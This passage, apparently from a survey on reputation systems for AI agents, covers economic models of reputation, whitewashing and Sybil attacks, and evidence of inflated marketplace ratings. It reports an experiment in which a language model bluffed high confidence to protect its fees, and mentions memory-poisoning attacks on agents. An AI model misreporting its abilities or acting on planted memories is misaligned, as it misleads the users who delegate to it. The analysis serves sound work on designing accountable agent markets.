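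Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit can't last. Suppose bad signals follow 5% of honest interactions and 30% of cheating ones, and clients expect a strategic agent to cheat. If clients are 50% sure that an agent is committed, one bad signal lowers their confidence to 14%. If they are 99.99% sure, it lowers their confidence only to 99.94%. So an agent with an excellent reputation can cheat occasionally with almost no damage to that reputation. But evidence of the cheating accumulates in the record, and eventually clients learn that the agent is strategic. From then on, everyone behaves as they would if clients had known this from the start.

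The proof assumes that the agent's type never changes, that any signal can follow any action, and that enough signals would reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour. It also assumes that honesty would not be the agent's best choice in a one-off deal. The proof does not establish when the agent's reputation will end, and a patient agent may keep its reputation for a long time.

One reply is that types do change. Cripps and colleagues themselves suggest that models of lasting reputation need some source of fresh uncertainty. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which an incompetent firm might replace a competent one at any time without customers noticing. Customers can never become certain of the firm's type, so each bad outcome continues to damage its reputation, and the firm can have a reason to make an effort forever if effort is cheap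 enough. If replacement happens every period, though, customers can learn nothing about the current firm from the record, and the incentive disappears.

Updating an AI agent's model could help deter misconduct, even though it makes old records less useful for telling good agents from bad ones. If clients know an agent might have changed, it has to keep proving itself. This only works if whoever controls the agent's conduct still benefits from its score after the update.

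The kind of signal also affects who has a reason to behave well. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models firms whose quality depends on past investment. When customers learn mainly from breakthroughs, firms with poor reputations have the most to gain from investing, and highly regarded firms invest less. When customers learn mainly from breakdowns, highly regarded firms have the strongest incentive to invest because they have the most to lose. A score based on complaints might therefore discipline highly rated agents better than one based on praise, provided that a complaint is strong enough evidence to damage a good record.

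### When concern for reputation makes good agents behave badly

In the models above, an agent protects its reputation by doing what clients want. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which the desire to look good instead destroys all the value. A car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic did but not whether they were necessary. Bad mechanics always replace the engine. Good mechanics want what is best for the customer but also want to be hired again.

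Suppose 1% of mechanics are bad, the right repair gains the customer $100, and the wrong one loses the customer $200. A good mechanic gains or loses the same amounts as the customer. A bad mechanic is twice as likely as a good one to replace any given engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After eight replacements in a row, the odds are 256 to 99 that the mechanic is bad, and customers stay away.

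A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row may find that the next car also needs a new one. Replacing it earns $100 today but loses all future customers. Doing a useless tune-up costs $200 today but proves that the mechanic is good, because bad mechanics never do tune-ups. If each later job is worth 10% less than the one before, the future business is worth $900, so the mechanic does the tune-up. Customers foresee this and stop hiring after seven engines instead of eight. A mechanic with six replacements then faces the same choice, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so even the first customer doesn't hire.

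This complete collapse depends on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Wolitzky explains that without it some hiring can occur, but its value to good mechanics and their customers still shrinks to zero as mechanics become more patient.

An AI agent that audits code could face the same problem if clients see how often it recommends an expensive rewrite but can't tell whether the rewrite was needed. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the problem persists even when customers also see how the repairs turned out, unless this information is perfectly accurate. The two main conditions for the problem are that clients can refuse to hire and that any conduct that would make them want to hire can also produce a signal that looks bad.

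The problem goes away if enough mechanics, more than a third with the numbers above, are committed to the right repair whatever it does to their reputation. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when customers have long-run objectives too. For example, a company that uses the same auditor repeatedly could accept some risk now to learn more about the auditor, whereas a one-time client has no reason to.

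*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that showing customers only recent periods doesn't solve the problem, however many periods they see. If they see many, bad signals discourage hiring, and the lack of hiring then discourages later customers. If they see only a few, mechanics have no reason to distort their repairs, but customers learn too little to change their decisions.

California's vehicle emissions tests create a related incentive. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that drivers are 30% more likely to return to a firm that passed them than to one that failed them. A firm that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to pass dirty cars, which pleases their drivers but leaves everyone else breathing the exhaust.

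### Building a record to exploit it

Last-mile betrayal, in which an agent behaves well until a big job comes along and then cheats on it, is profitable when jobs vary enough in size. The gain from cheating grows with the size of the job, but the agent can't lose more than the value of its future business.

Suppose that business is worth $4,000 and that a single bad signal would end it. If cheating raises the chance of a bad signal from 5% to 30%, it adds an expected loss of 25% of $4,000, or $1,000, so cheating is profitable on any job where it gains more than that. If the chance rises only from 5% to 7%, cheating is profitable once the gain exceeds $80.

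A platform could therefore cap the possible gain from cheating on any job at (*d* − *f*) times the agent's future business. A higher cap is justified if the agent has more future business to lose or the platform has better detection, but not by a long clean record by itself. The cap should fall as an agent approaches retirement, because it has less future business to lose.

The small jobs may cost a dishonest agent nothing, since they can be profitable themselves. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that internet sellers could build a reputation quickly, intending to cash in on it. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a study of eBay, notes that sellers can collect favourable feedback by making purchases, so they may not have to sell anything first. If owners can sell identities, a cheat can also buy an established record. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, competent newcomers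 buy names with middling reputations and improve them, while some incompetent newcomers buy names with excellent reputations and deplete them.

### When an agent's advice affects whether it is tested

Users often ask an agent whether it can do a task before deciding to delegate it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself at some cost or pay an agent a smaller fee to try it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one tries to maximise its fees. The user sees how the agent performs only if she delegates, so an agent can report low confidence to avoid a failure that would have damaged its reputation.

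Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium in a two-period version of the game. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. Bluffing would then not damage an agent's reputation, so strategic agents would bluff. A strategic agent whose reputation would survive a failure always reports high confidence. One whose reputation would not survive bluffs every time if today's fee matters enough compared with the next one, and some of the time otherwise. Strategic agents can also report low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

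A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. The 56% is an average across 100 combinations of beliefs and payoffs, including 36 in which the report couldn't affect the model's earnings. Where the theory predicts that the agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It was more cautious than predicted because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

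The distortion also appeared on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being correct. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the share correct fell from 87% outside the game to 74% inside it. These results come from one model facing a simulated user, so the exact rates may not carry over to other agents.

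Arghal and colleagues use the bluffing rates from the first experiment to calculate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. Even if she knows exactly how the agent bluffs, 71% of this loss remains, because she can no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy.

This also affects reputation scores, which usually cover only the tasks that users delegate. In the experiment, agents succeed on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a weak one finds 20% easy. If both report their confidence honestly and users delegate only when it is high, both succeed on 85% of delegated tasks, so the score doesn't distinguish them. A platform could instead assign some tasks at random, regardless of reported confidence, and base the score on those. The able agent would then succeed 71% of the time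 and the weak one 29%.

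## Theory of cheap identities: whitewashing and Sybil attacks

The deterrence calculations so far assumed that an agent with a bad record has to keep it. If its principal can open a new identity, a bad signal can never cost more than starting again. In the earlier example, a bad signal had to cost the agent $40 when signals were clear and $500 when they were weak. A platform that charges $5 for a new account and treats newcomers well can't impose either penalty.

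### Why newcomers pay dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a large online community in which strangers meet in random pairs. Each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After every period, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see what each identity did in the past, but players can change identity for free, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

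If identities were permanent, players could easily sustain full cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules last time, and cheating anyone who didn't. This strategy fails when identities are free, because a player can cheat, collect a payoff of 2, and return as a newcomer.

The community could instead punish everybody, so that after a single act of cheating all players cheat forever. A cheater would then gain nothing by changing identity, and in theory nobody would ever cheat. But one typing error or one vandal would end cooperation for good.

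A more robust convention imposes dues on newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats. The newcomer counts as a veteran from the next period on. If a tenth of the players are new in each period, a veteran expects to earn 1.1 per period and a newcomer expects to lose 0.8. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 immediately, but coming back as a newcomer lowers the cheater's expected payoff in the next period by 1.9, or 1.71 after allowing for the one-in-ten chance of leaving first. This loss is larger than the gain, so veterans do better by cooperating with each other.

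The dues are wasteful, because a newcomer and a veteran get a combined payoff of 1 instead of 2. If a tenth of players are new, this happens in 18% of meetings and lowers the average payoff per player from 1 to 0.91. Veterans could still deter cheating if they collected dues in only 60% of these meetings, which would raise the average to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than paying dues.

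The waste grows with turnover. If 30% of players were new in each period, full dues would lower the average payoff to 0.79. This matters for AI agents because developers create and retire them quickly. The model may also understate the waste, because its newcomers can't refuse to join, while a real developer facing a period of losses might stay away.

### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

A platform can also charge a fee for each identity. If the fee is at least as large as the gain from cheating and starting again, clients can trust newcomers from their first job. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee only transfers money, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. However, a fee excludes participants who expect to gain little. In the example with weak signals, the required $500 fee would keep out every agent that expects to earn less than $500.

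The fee also doesn't remove the cost of false alarms. If one bad signal makes an identity worthless, an honest agent that gets bad signals on 5% of its jobs has to buy a new identity every 20 jobs on average. At $500 per identity, that comes to $25 per job, which is what false alarms already cost honest agents in that example.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider gives each person only one identifier per arena, such as a group of related forums. Encryption keeps the identifier separate from the person's real name. Friedman and Resnick argue that people would choose these identifiers because doing so commits them to keeping their record, and that cooperation would be as high as under real names.

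They describe a woman who joined an online support group for eating disorders with an invented story. After the group found out and expelled her, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to others. If these groups had formed a single arena, being expelled from one could have excluded her from the rest.

For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal, since a principal can create any number of agents. If a company could get a separate certificate for each of its thousand agents, it could discard the certificates as easily as accounts.

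### When it pays to cheat and restart

*Tempting the Agent* models an agent whose reputation determines how much money clients entrust to it. An honest agent keeps a fee, while a dishonest one steals part of the money and restarts under a new identity. The basic trade-off is easiest to see when reputation changes slowly enough for the agent to treat it as constant.

Let *v* be the money that the agent handles per period, *r* its fee as a share of *v*, and θ the share it can steal. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, restarting costs *K*, and the new identity will be worth *V*₀ next period. The agent gains by cheating if:

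θ*v* − *K* + δ*V*₀ > *rv* / (1 − δ)

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a week and keeps 6%, or $600. If a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today, honest work forever is worth $6,000. If the agent can steal 70% of one week's money, cheating brings $7,000. If we ignore the small value of the new identity, restarting must cost at least $1,000 to keep the agent honest.

An agent that handles $1 million a week would need a restart cost of $100,000, so a fixed entry fee that deters small agents would not deter large ones. With these numbers, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because it increases the money available to steal by more than it increases the value of future fees. In general, this happens when θ is greater than *r*/(1 − δ).

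The result depends heavily on patience, and an agent for which future income loses 10% of its value per week is very impatient. If the loss is 5%, honest work is worth $12,000 and a better reputation makes the agent less inclined to cheat. It then stays honest even if new identities are free, provided newcomers get little business. If a new identity attracts $100 in its first week, stealing and restarting every week is worth about $8,300 in total. If it attracts $400, the total is about $12,300, so the agent does better by stealing. Clients can therefore trust newcomers with a little money without making theft the better choice, but the limit here is under 4% of what they entrust to the established agent.

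In the model, forcing an agent that cheats to take a new identity can also be a harsher punishment than lowering its score, because an agent that keeps its identity keeps its long record, which still attracts some clients. In the numerical results, agents generally have reason to cheat at fewer levels of reputation when the punishment is to start again from almost nothing.

A platform can also require a deposit and confiscate it from agents that cheat. In the impatient case, a deposit of 25% of weekly volume would reduce the gain from stealing to $4,500. If tying up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per week, honest work is still worth $5,250, so the agent stays honest. But deposits make additional business less profitable, so honest agents have less reason to invest in the quality that would attract it.

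All of this assumes that cheating always leads to a restart and that honest work never does. If some complaints were false, the platform would sometimes confiscate an honest agent's deposit. Losing the deposit once a year on average would cost the agent in the example another $48 a week.

### Honest agents restart too

Noise also gives honest agents a reason to abandon their identities. Suppose a platform, to welcome newcomers, starts their Beta score at 0.9 by giving each one nine imaginary good outcomes and one imaginary bad one. An agent with *k* bad signals in its first ten jobs then scores (19 − *k*)/20. One bad signal leaves it at 0.9, the same as a newcomer. Two or more leave it at 0.85 or lower, so its principal would gain by opening a new identity.

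This happens to 8.6% of good agents with a bad-signal rate of 5%, and to 15.2% of bad agents with a rate of 7%. If all of them restart, no identity scores below 0.9, so a rule that flags low scores will flag nobody. The average gap between the scores of good and bad agents shrinks from only 0.010 to less than 0.006.

If a tenth of all agents are bad, 84% of those that restart are good agents that were unlucky. A client who distrusts new identities therefore mostly penalises bad luck. But bad agents benefit more from restarting in the long run. Wald's sequential test needs about 700 outcomes on average to flag an agent with a 7% failure rate, and an agent that leaves after its first bad patch will rarely accumulate that many.

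Starting newcomers at 0.5 would almost eliminate these restarts. An agent would need six bad signals in ten jobs to fall below a newcomer, which happens to about 3 in a million good agents and 20 in a million bad ones. But a good newcomer would then need eight jobs in a row without a bad signal to reach 0.9. About a third would get a bad signal first and need at least 18 jobs.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) simulates a similar trade-off for a proposed network where researchers publish and assess one another's work. When new accounts start near the 27th percentile, 23% of honest accounts would rank higher if they restarted. If new accounts started at the median, about half would. These figures follow almost by definition, because an account placed at a given percentile outranks roughly that share of the others.

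In Prost's simulation of newcomers' progress, excellent researchers who started low reached the median in 10 to 14 weeks, and starting them at the median instead changed no group's final rank by more than seven percentile points. Starting low therefore delayed these researchers only briefly. But researchers whose good work went unrecognised for its first year took about 70 weeks to reach the median.

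Reserving a tenth of all reading for the least-read papers also helped. The chance that a paper by an average newcomer would soon get at least five readers rose from 5% to 51%. A market for AI agents could similarly reserve some jobs for newcomers without raising their scores. The jobs would have to be small because agents that steal and return under new identities would get them too.

Prost's design tries to make new identities harder to establish, but it doesn't remove the incentive to restart with one. Existing members can vouch for newcomers but are liable for them, and new accounts go through about six months of probation. The simulations use invented data and don't test whether these measures would be enough to deter restarting.

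### Sybil identities

A principal can also run many identities at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers computer networks that rely on redundancy for security, for example by asking several participants the same question. Suppose a client asks five randomly chosen raters about an agent and believes the majority. If there are 100 honest raters, one dishonest rater makes little difference. But if that rater opens 900 identities, 90% of raters are fake, and at least three of the five the client asks will be fake about 99% of the time.

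Douceur shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all participants have similar resources. If everyone had the same computing power, a network could give every identity a hard computation at the same moment, and nobody could finish two in time. In practice, an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of a small user can support far more identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes tests of computing power, storage, bandwidth and internet addresses, which some researchers recommend only as a deterrent. An attacker who controls other people's computers can pass the address test.

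Even certifying an identity doesn't show how its owner behaves, so some researchers have looked for scoring formulas that fake identities can't exploit. In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score can achieve this, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same number. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of interactions, not on the participants' names.

A symmetric reputation score is vulnerable to Sybil attacks because an attacker can copy the pattern of endorsements. Suppose agent A has the highest score because B, C and D have endorsed it. An attacker creates identities A′, B′, C′ and D′ and has them make the same endorsements among themselves. A symmetric score can't distinguish the copy from the original, so A′ must score as high as A. The attacker can copy a network of any size, and software makes this easy.

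The proof doesn't cover scores that start from a trusted identity. A client can start with its own experience, then add the judgments of those it trusts, then of those they trust, and so on. The copied agents score nothing because nobody connected to the client has endorsed them. To score above zero, the attacker has to earn an endorsement from someone in the client's network, and flow-based scores limit how much trust can pass through that endorsement to any fake identity. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind are Sybil-proof, meaning that an attacker can't use fake identities to get a higher score or overtake anyone.

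Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, consider this definition too weak because it looks at each fake identity separately. If an attacker has a score of 5 and creates 100 fakes behind it, a flow-based score can cap each fake at 5, but together they may still have 500. If clients give work or credit to each identity according to its own score, the attacker can multiply a small honest contribution. Stannat and colleagues therefore add up what all of an attacker's identities gain and compare the total with what the attacker contributed.

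Starting from a trusted identity also has drawbacks. An honest newcomer with no connections gets the same zero score as a fake. Clients who start from different trusted identities get different scores for the same agent, so a registry that wants one public score has to choose whom to trust for everyone. This restores some of the central authority that many open registries want to avoid. Prost's design spreads this power by computing trust from several separate groups and taking the median, so an attacker would have to capture at least half of the groups to push the result outside the range of the others.

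Another defence is to combine several signals so that faking one damages another. In Prost's simulations, 400 fake endorsements raised a newcomer by 42 percentile points when the score was the average of an account's signals. The same attack lowered the newcomer by 62 points when the score was the account's worst signal, because the fake endorsers were not trusted much themselves. But using the worst signal ranked honest accounts less accurately, and the correlation between their scores and their true quality was 0.51 instead of 0.62. Prost hasn't yet tested attackers who look for the best mix of attacks.

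### Agents without a stable self

The remedies so far assume that a bad record can change an agent's behaviour if the agent can't escape it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, dispute this for language-model agents. They argue that reputation disciplines people because the person who suffers from a bad record also makes the next decision. A language-model agent, in their view, has no lasting self that could connect the two.

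A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent that receives a terrible rating starts its next job with the same weights. It may read about the rating in its context or in an external memory, but its operator can erase or edit both. Hu and colleagues imagine writing into an agent's context that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent may express regret and promise to reform, but it retains none of this once its operator clears the context. Deleting the agent also achieves little, because its operator can start an identical copy within seconds. Other agents don't see the punishment, so they can't learn from it.

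Hu and colleagues also argue that a score may describe an agent that no longer exists, since operators can replace the agent behind an identity. Outsiders can query a trusted agent many times, train a copy, and run a modified version under another name. Even without a swap, an agent's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made the same model's output up to six times as toxic. They also cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate. A hijacked agent is more dangerous if it has a good score, because other agents trust it.

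Hu and colleagues compare scoring such an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled who is responsible for what in these cases, and an AI agent doesn't even have a single body to hold responsible. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents. They want systems that tie each identity to a specific configuration, monitor the agent's actions in real time and stop it automatically when it breaks the rules.

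Hu and colleagues' case relies partly on stronger theorems than Friedman and Resnick or Cheng and Friedman proved. They write that cooperation collapses when identities are free, but Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of it survives if newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Hu and colleagues also write that no Sybil-proof score can exist for language-model agents, although Cheng and Friedman ruled out only symmetric scores.

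More importantly, their point about punishment applies only to deterrence. A score can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones even if the agents feel nothing, just as a car model's accident record is useful to buyers. Fixed weights even help here, because an agent that doesn't learn from its jobs is easier to predict from its past. Hu and colleagues reply that operators change agents too often and too quietly for the record to stay relevant. This is a serious objection. Tying identities to configurations, as they propose, would largely meet it, but records would be short because scores would reset at every update.

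### Binding scores to principals

Reputation scores can deter an agent's principal even if the agent itself doesn't care about its score or remember what it did. Hu and colleagues accept that this can work for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of a long chain may take the blame without having understood or controlled what happened. This kind of deterrence fails completely for agents with no principal, such as those created by other agents or abandoned by their owners while still running. Hu and colleagues think the market is moving in this direction.

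But clients can refuse to hire agents without a principal, demand a deposit from them or limit them to tiny jobs. In answer to another objection, Hu and colleagues say that corporate reputation works, even though corporations have no bodies, because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. The same people could bear the consequences of an agent's score, which also supports binding scores to principals.

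Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose doing this through an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own, and that can hold property, sign contracts and go to court. Hu and colleagues object that this changes who is liable without making the agent itself accountable. However, a liable owner with enough control over the agent is sufficient for deterrence.

A registry entry alone doesn't provide such an owner. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes protocol identity, a lasting entry in a registry, from economic identity, which ties that entry to someone who can be made to pay. The ERC-8004 standard provides only a protocol identity, so a registry that uses it needs another way to establish who is liable.

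Binding scores to principals also gives clients more evidence. A principal with 150 agents that have each done ten jobs has 1,500 outcomes, enough to distinguish a bad-signal rate of 5% from one of 7%. But pooling the outcomes makes sense only if the agents are similar. Otherwise, a principal's many good agents can hide a bad one, or one bad agent can ruin the score of the rest.

Principals can be cheap to replace too. If a new shell company costs $500, it won't deter the impatient agent in the earlier example once that agent handles more than $5,000 a week. A platform would have to check who owns the company, which takes more work and reveals more about the people behind it.

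That loss of privacy can be serious. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity, and whistleblowers and political dissidents also need it. If every transaction carried the name of an agent's principal, an agent that searches for medical advice, buys goods and contacts journalists would expose all of these activities as its principal's. In *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, Makridis (2026) argues that digital credentials can let people prove who they are without being named in public, so that accountability depends on lasting records and credible sanctions.

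Such credentials can protect privacy while letting a platform exclude a cheat. Compensation is harder, because a victim can't sue a principal whom nobody can identify. Someone would have to keep a record of who holds each credential and disclose it when necessary, perhaps after a court order. The size of each arena involves a similar trade-off. If every marketplace issues its own identifiers, a cheat can move from one to the next, but a single identifier for all of them lets marketplaces combine their records on each principal.

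Binding also makes entry harder for newcomers, who have to pay for identity checks and may fail them if they lack the right documents. An established company can launch an untested agent under its existing score, while a new company with a better agent starts with no record.

Finally, honest principals can no longer discard a score lowered by bad luck. In the example with a starting score of 0.9, the 8.6% of good agents with two or more bad signals in ten jobs would have to keep their low scores. An agent with exactly two bad signals would recover to about 0.93 on average after another 90 jobs, but only if clients kept hiring it.

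## Observation of online marketplaces: inflated ratings, missing complaints and fake reviews

The calculations so far have taken the detection rate and the false-complaint rate as given. Human marketplaces have collected ratings for about thirty years, and their records give a rough idea of these rates in practice.

### Rating inflation

Rating inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The average rating of freelancers rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which they could get data.

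Ratings rose just as much for first-time employers, first-time freelancers, cheap jobs and expensive jobs, so a change in who used the site, or for what, probably doesn't explain the increase. Better work would also raise ratings, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were to separate quality from leniency.

They trained a statistical model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the later texts. By this measure, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. A larger training sample from later years gives 57%, and *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study, gives at least 35% to 45%. These estimates are too low if written praise has inflated as well. The same words came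 with more stars over time. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

From April 2013, the site also asked employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again. It promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. A 2019 version of the paper by Filippas and colleagues compares these answers with the public ratings for the same jobs:

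| Would hire again (private answer) | Share of employers | Gave 3 stars or fewer in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 0% | 96% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 1% | 71% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 17% | 34% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 62% | 16% |

If an employer's private answer that they would not rehire a worker counts as harm, and a public rating of three stars or fewer counts as a complaint, then employers publicly reported about 37% of harmful cases (the detection rate) and complained in about 0.2% of the others (the false-complaint rate). These rates are rough, because an employer can have harmless reasons for not rehiring someone, and employers may be too kind even in private.

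### Why raters are lenient

A bad rating makes it harder for a freelancer to find work, so an employer who leaves one may feel guilty or have to deal with an angry freelancer. Freelancers on this site can't retaliate with a bad rating, because the site reveals both ratings at the same time. Still, in a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

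A change in March 2015 helps to separate employers' guilt from their fear of retaliation. The site began to publish each freelancer's average private score, and updated it only after every five new scores so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Employers who feared only retaliation would have had little reason to change their private scores, but the scores began to rise immediately, while the written reviews hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the review text jumped by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale and then grew by 0.011 points a month.

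That is only about 0.2 points in the first year, but the average was already above 9. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers don't want to harm freelancers. They also suggest that freelancers may have begun asking for good private scores once these mattered.

Ratings became less honest when they had consequences. This is a problem for proposals to tie an AI agent's access rights to its score, because a bad rating would then do more damage. However, Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products instead of other people. Clients may feel little guilt about giving an AI agent one star, unless they know the small business behind it.

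Filippas and colleagues also explain why ratings keep rising. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating looks bad and does more harm, so employers become reluctant to give even that. However, their formal model has only two ratings, good and bad, and in it inflation makes a good rating less informative without making a bad one look worse. Suppose half of freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. If all employers are honest, a freelancer whose last rating was good has a 68% chance of succeeding at the next job, compared with 32% after a bad rating. If nearly all dissatisfied employers give good ratings instead, a good rating implies only about a 50% chance, while a bad one still implies 32%.

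The penalty for a bad rating therefore falls from 36 points to 18 as lying becomes more common, which slows inflation. The penalty can grow, as in the verbal explanation, only if the scale has middle grades that can change from respectable to damaging.

### How a ceiling removes information

Clients can't correct for inflated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount when many ratings are at the maximum. That correction would work if every rating rose by the same amount, such as half a star.

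Suppose 80% of seller A's clients are delighted, 15% are satisfied and 5% are unhappy. For seller B, the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. At first, delighted clients give five stars, satisfied clients give four and unhappy clients give two, so A averages 4.7 and B averages 4.3. Later, satisfied clients also give five stars and unhappy clients give four, so A averages 4.95 and B averages 4.90.

A is still ahead, but it takes many more ratings to show it. The share of ratings below five stars used to be 20% for A and 50% for B, and about 24 ratings were enough to tell them apart with 5% error rates. Now the shares are 5% and 10%, and it takes about 290. B has a 35% chance of a perfect score after ten ratings. Stretching the scale so that 4.90 becomes 4.3 again doesn't help, because it enlarges differences due to chance as much as differences in quality.

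Filippas and colleagues find signs of this loss in the labour market. Between 2007 and 2016, the share of variation in ratings not explained by differences between freelancers rose from 32% to 70%. Some of this rise could be an artefact of freelancers doing more jobs, because the method counts some luck as quality when each freelancer has only a few jobs in a quarter. But the result was similar when Filippas and colleagues changed the minimum number of jobs.

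Airbnb's ratings are also close to the maximum. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2021), in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, collected ratings for about 200,000 properties in 2015 and a million in 2018, all with at least three reviews. Airbnb rounds averages to the nearest half star, and 94% of properties had 4.5 or 5 stars in 2015, compared with 91% in 2018. On the travel site TripAdvisor, only 26% of hotels had ratings that high in 2015.

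Airbnb's high ratings may reflect better stays rather than inflation. TripAdvisor's holiday rentals, which are more like Airbnb's properties, were rated much higher than its hotels, with 84% at 4.5 stars or above. Zervas and colleagues therefore matched 2,234 Airbnb listings with the same properties on TripAdvisor. The number with at least 4.5 stars was 14% higher on Airbnb, but the average ratings differed by only 0.1 stars.

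The two sites disagreed much more about which properties were better. In 2015, the rank correlation was 0.33 in Los Angeles and 0.05 in San Diego. The sites therefore put about two thirds of pairs in the same order in Los Angeles, but only 52% or 53% in San Diego, barely better than chance. The ceiling probably explains part of this. About 44% of pairs of matched properties would have the same star rating on Airbnb, and Zervas and colleagues broke ties by the number of reviews, which measures popularity more than quality. Guests on the two sites may also have different tastes. Without independent inspections of the properties, we can't tell which site's ranking is more accurate.

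### Missing complaints

Dissatisfied clients may also leave no feedback. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, examined 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from April to September 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of this feedback was positive.

Buyers and sellers rated each other, and Dellarocas and Wood use this to estimate how the silent buyers felt. In a simplified example with invented numbers, when the buyer leaves praise, the seller praises the buyer 72% of the time and complains 2% of the time. When the buyer complains, the seller leaves praise 40% of the time and complains 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, the seller says nothing.

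Between these two groups of sales, sellers' praise falls by 32 percentage points but their complaints rise by only 8. If every seller is either satisfied or dissatisfied, the share of satisfied sellers must fall by as much as the share of dissatisfied ones rises, so dissatisfied sellers must leave feedback only a quarter as often. In the group with more praise, sellers leave praise after 72% of sales and complaints after 2%. If dissatisfied sellers left feedback as often as satisfied ones, complaints would be four times as common, and the total would be 72 + 4 × 2 = 80%. Satisfied sellers therefore leave feedback 80% of the time and dissatisfied ones 20%. The same method works for buyers' feedback when it is compared across groups of sellers.

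The real model has three levels of satisfaction and uses every combination of praise, complaint and silence. It estimates that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, 17.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% were very dissatisfied. Feedback came from 82% of satisfied buyers and 41% of very dissatisfied buyers, but from less than 2% of mildly dissatisfied buyers.

Together, these estimates imply that only about 4% of dissatisfied buyers left a neutral or negative rating, and that about 55% of buyers who left no feedback were dissatisfied. A site that counted missing feedback as positive would therefore be wrong more than half the time. Dellarocas and Wood recommend that eBay show how many of a trader's transactions received no feedback.

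The estimates rest on only 191 negative and 163 neutral ratings from buyers. The 95% confidence interval for how often very dissatisfied buyers left feedback runs from 22% to 77%. The model also assumes that traders either report honestly or stay silent. This may not hold, since in the labour-market data 28% of employers who would definitely not rehire a freelancer still gave four stars or more in public. If eBay buyers did the same, more of them were dissatisfied than estimated.

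The simple model also leaves out the effect of one trader's feedback on the other's. A more detailed version uses the timing of feedback to account for this. Its estimates suggest that a trader who has received praise is more likely to return it and to keep quiet about a minor problem. The estimated share of satisfied buyers is similar, at 78.9%.

Buyers can be dissatisfied even when the seller is honest, though. Some complained about slow shipping, and others may have misunderstood how eBay works. Non-delivery was the most common reason for a negative rating, so the detection rate for actual cheating could be well above 4%.

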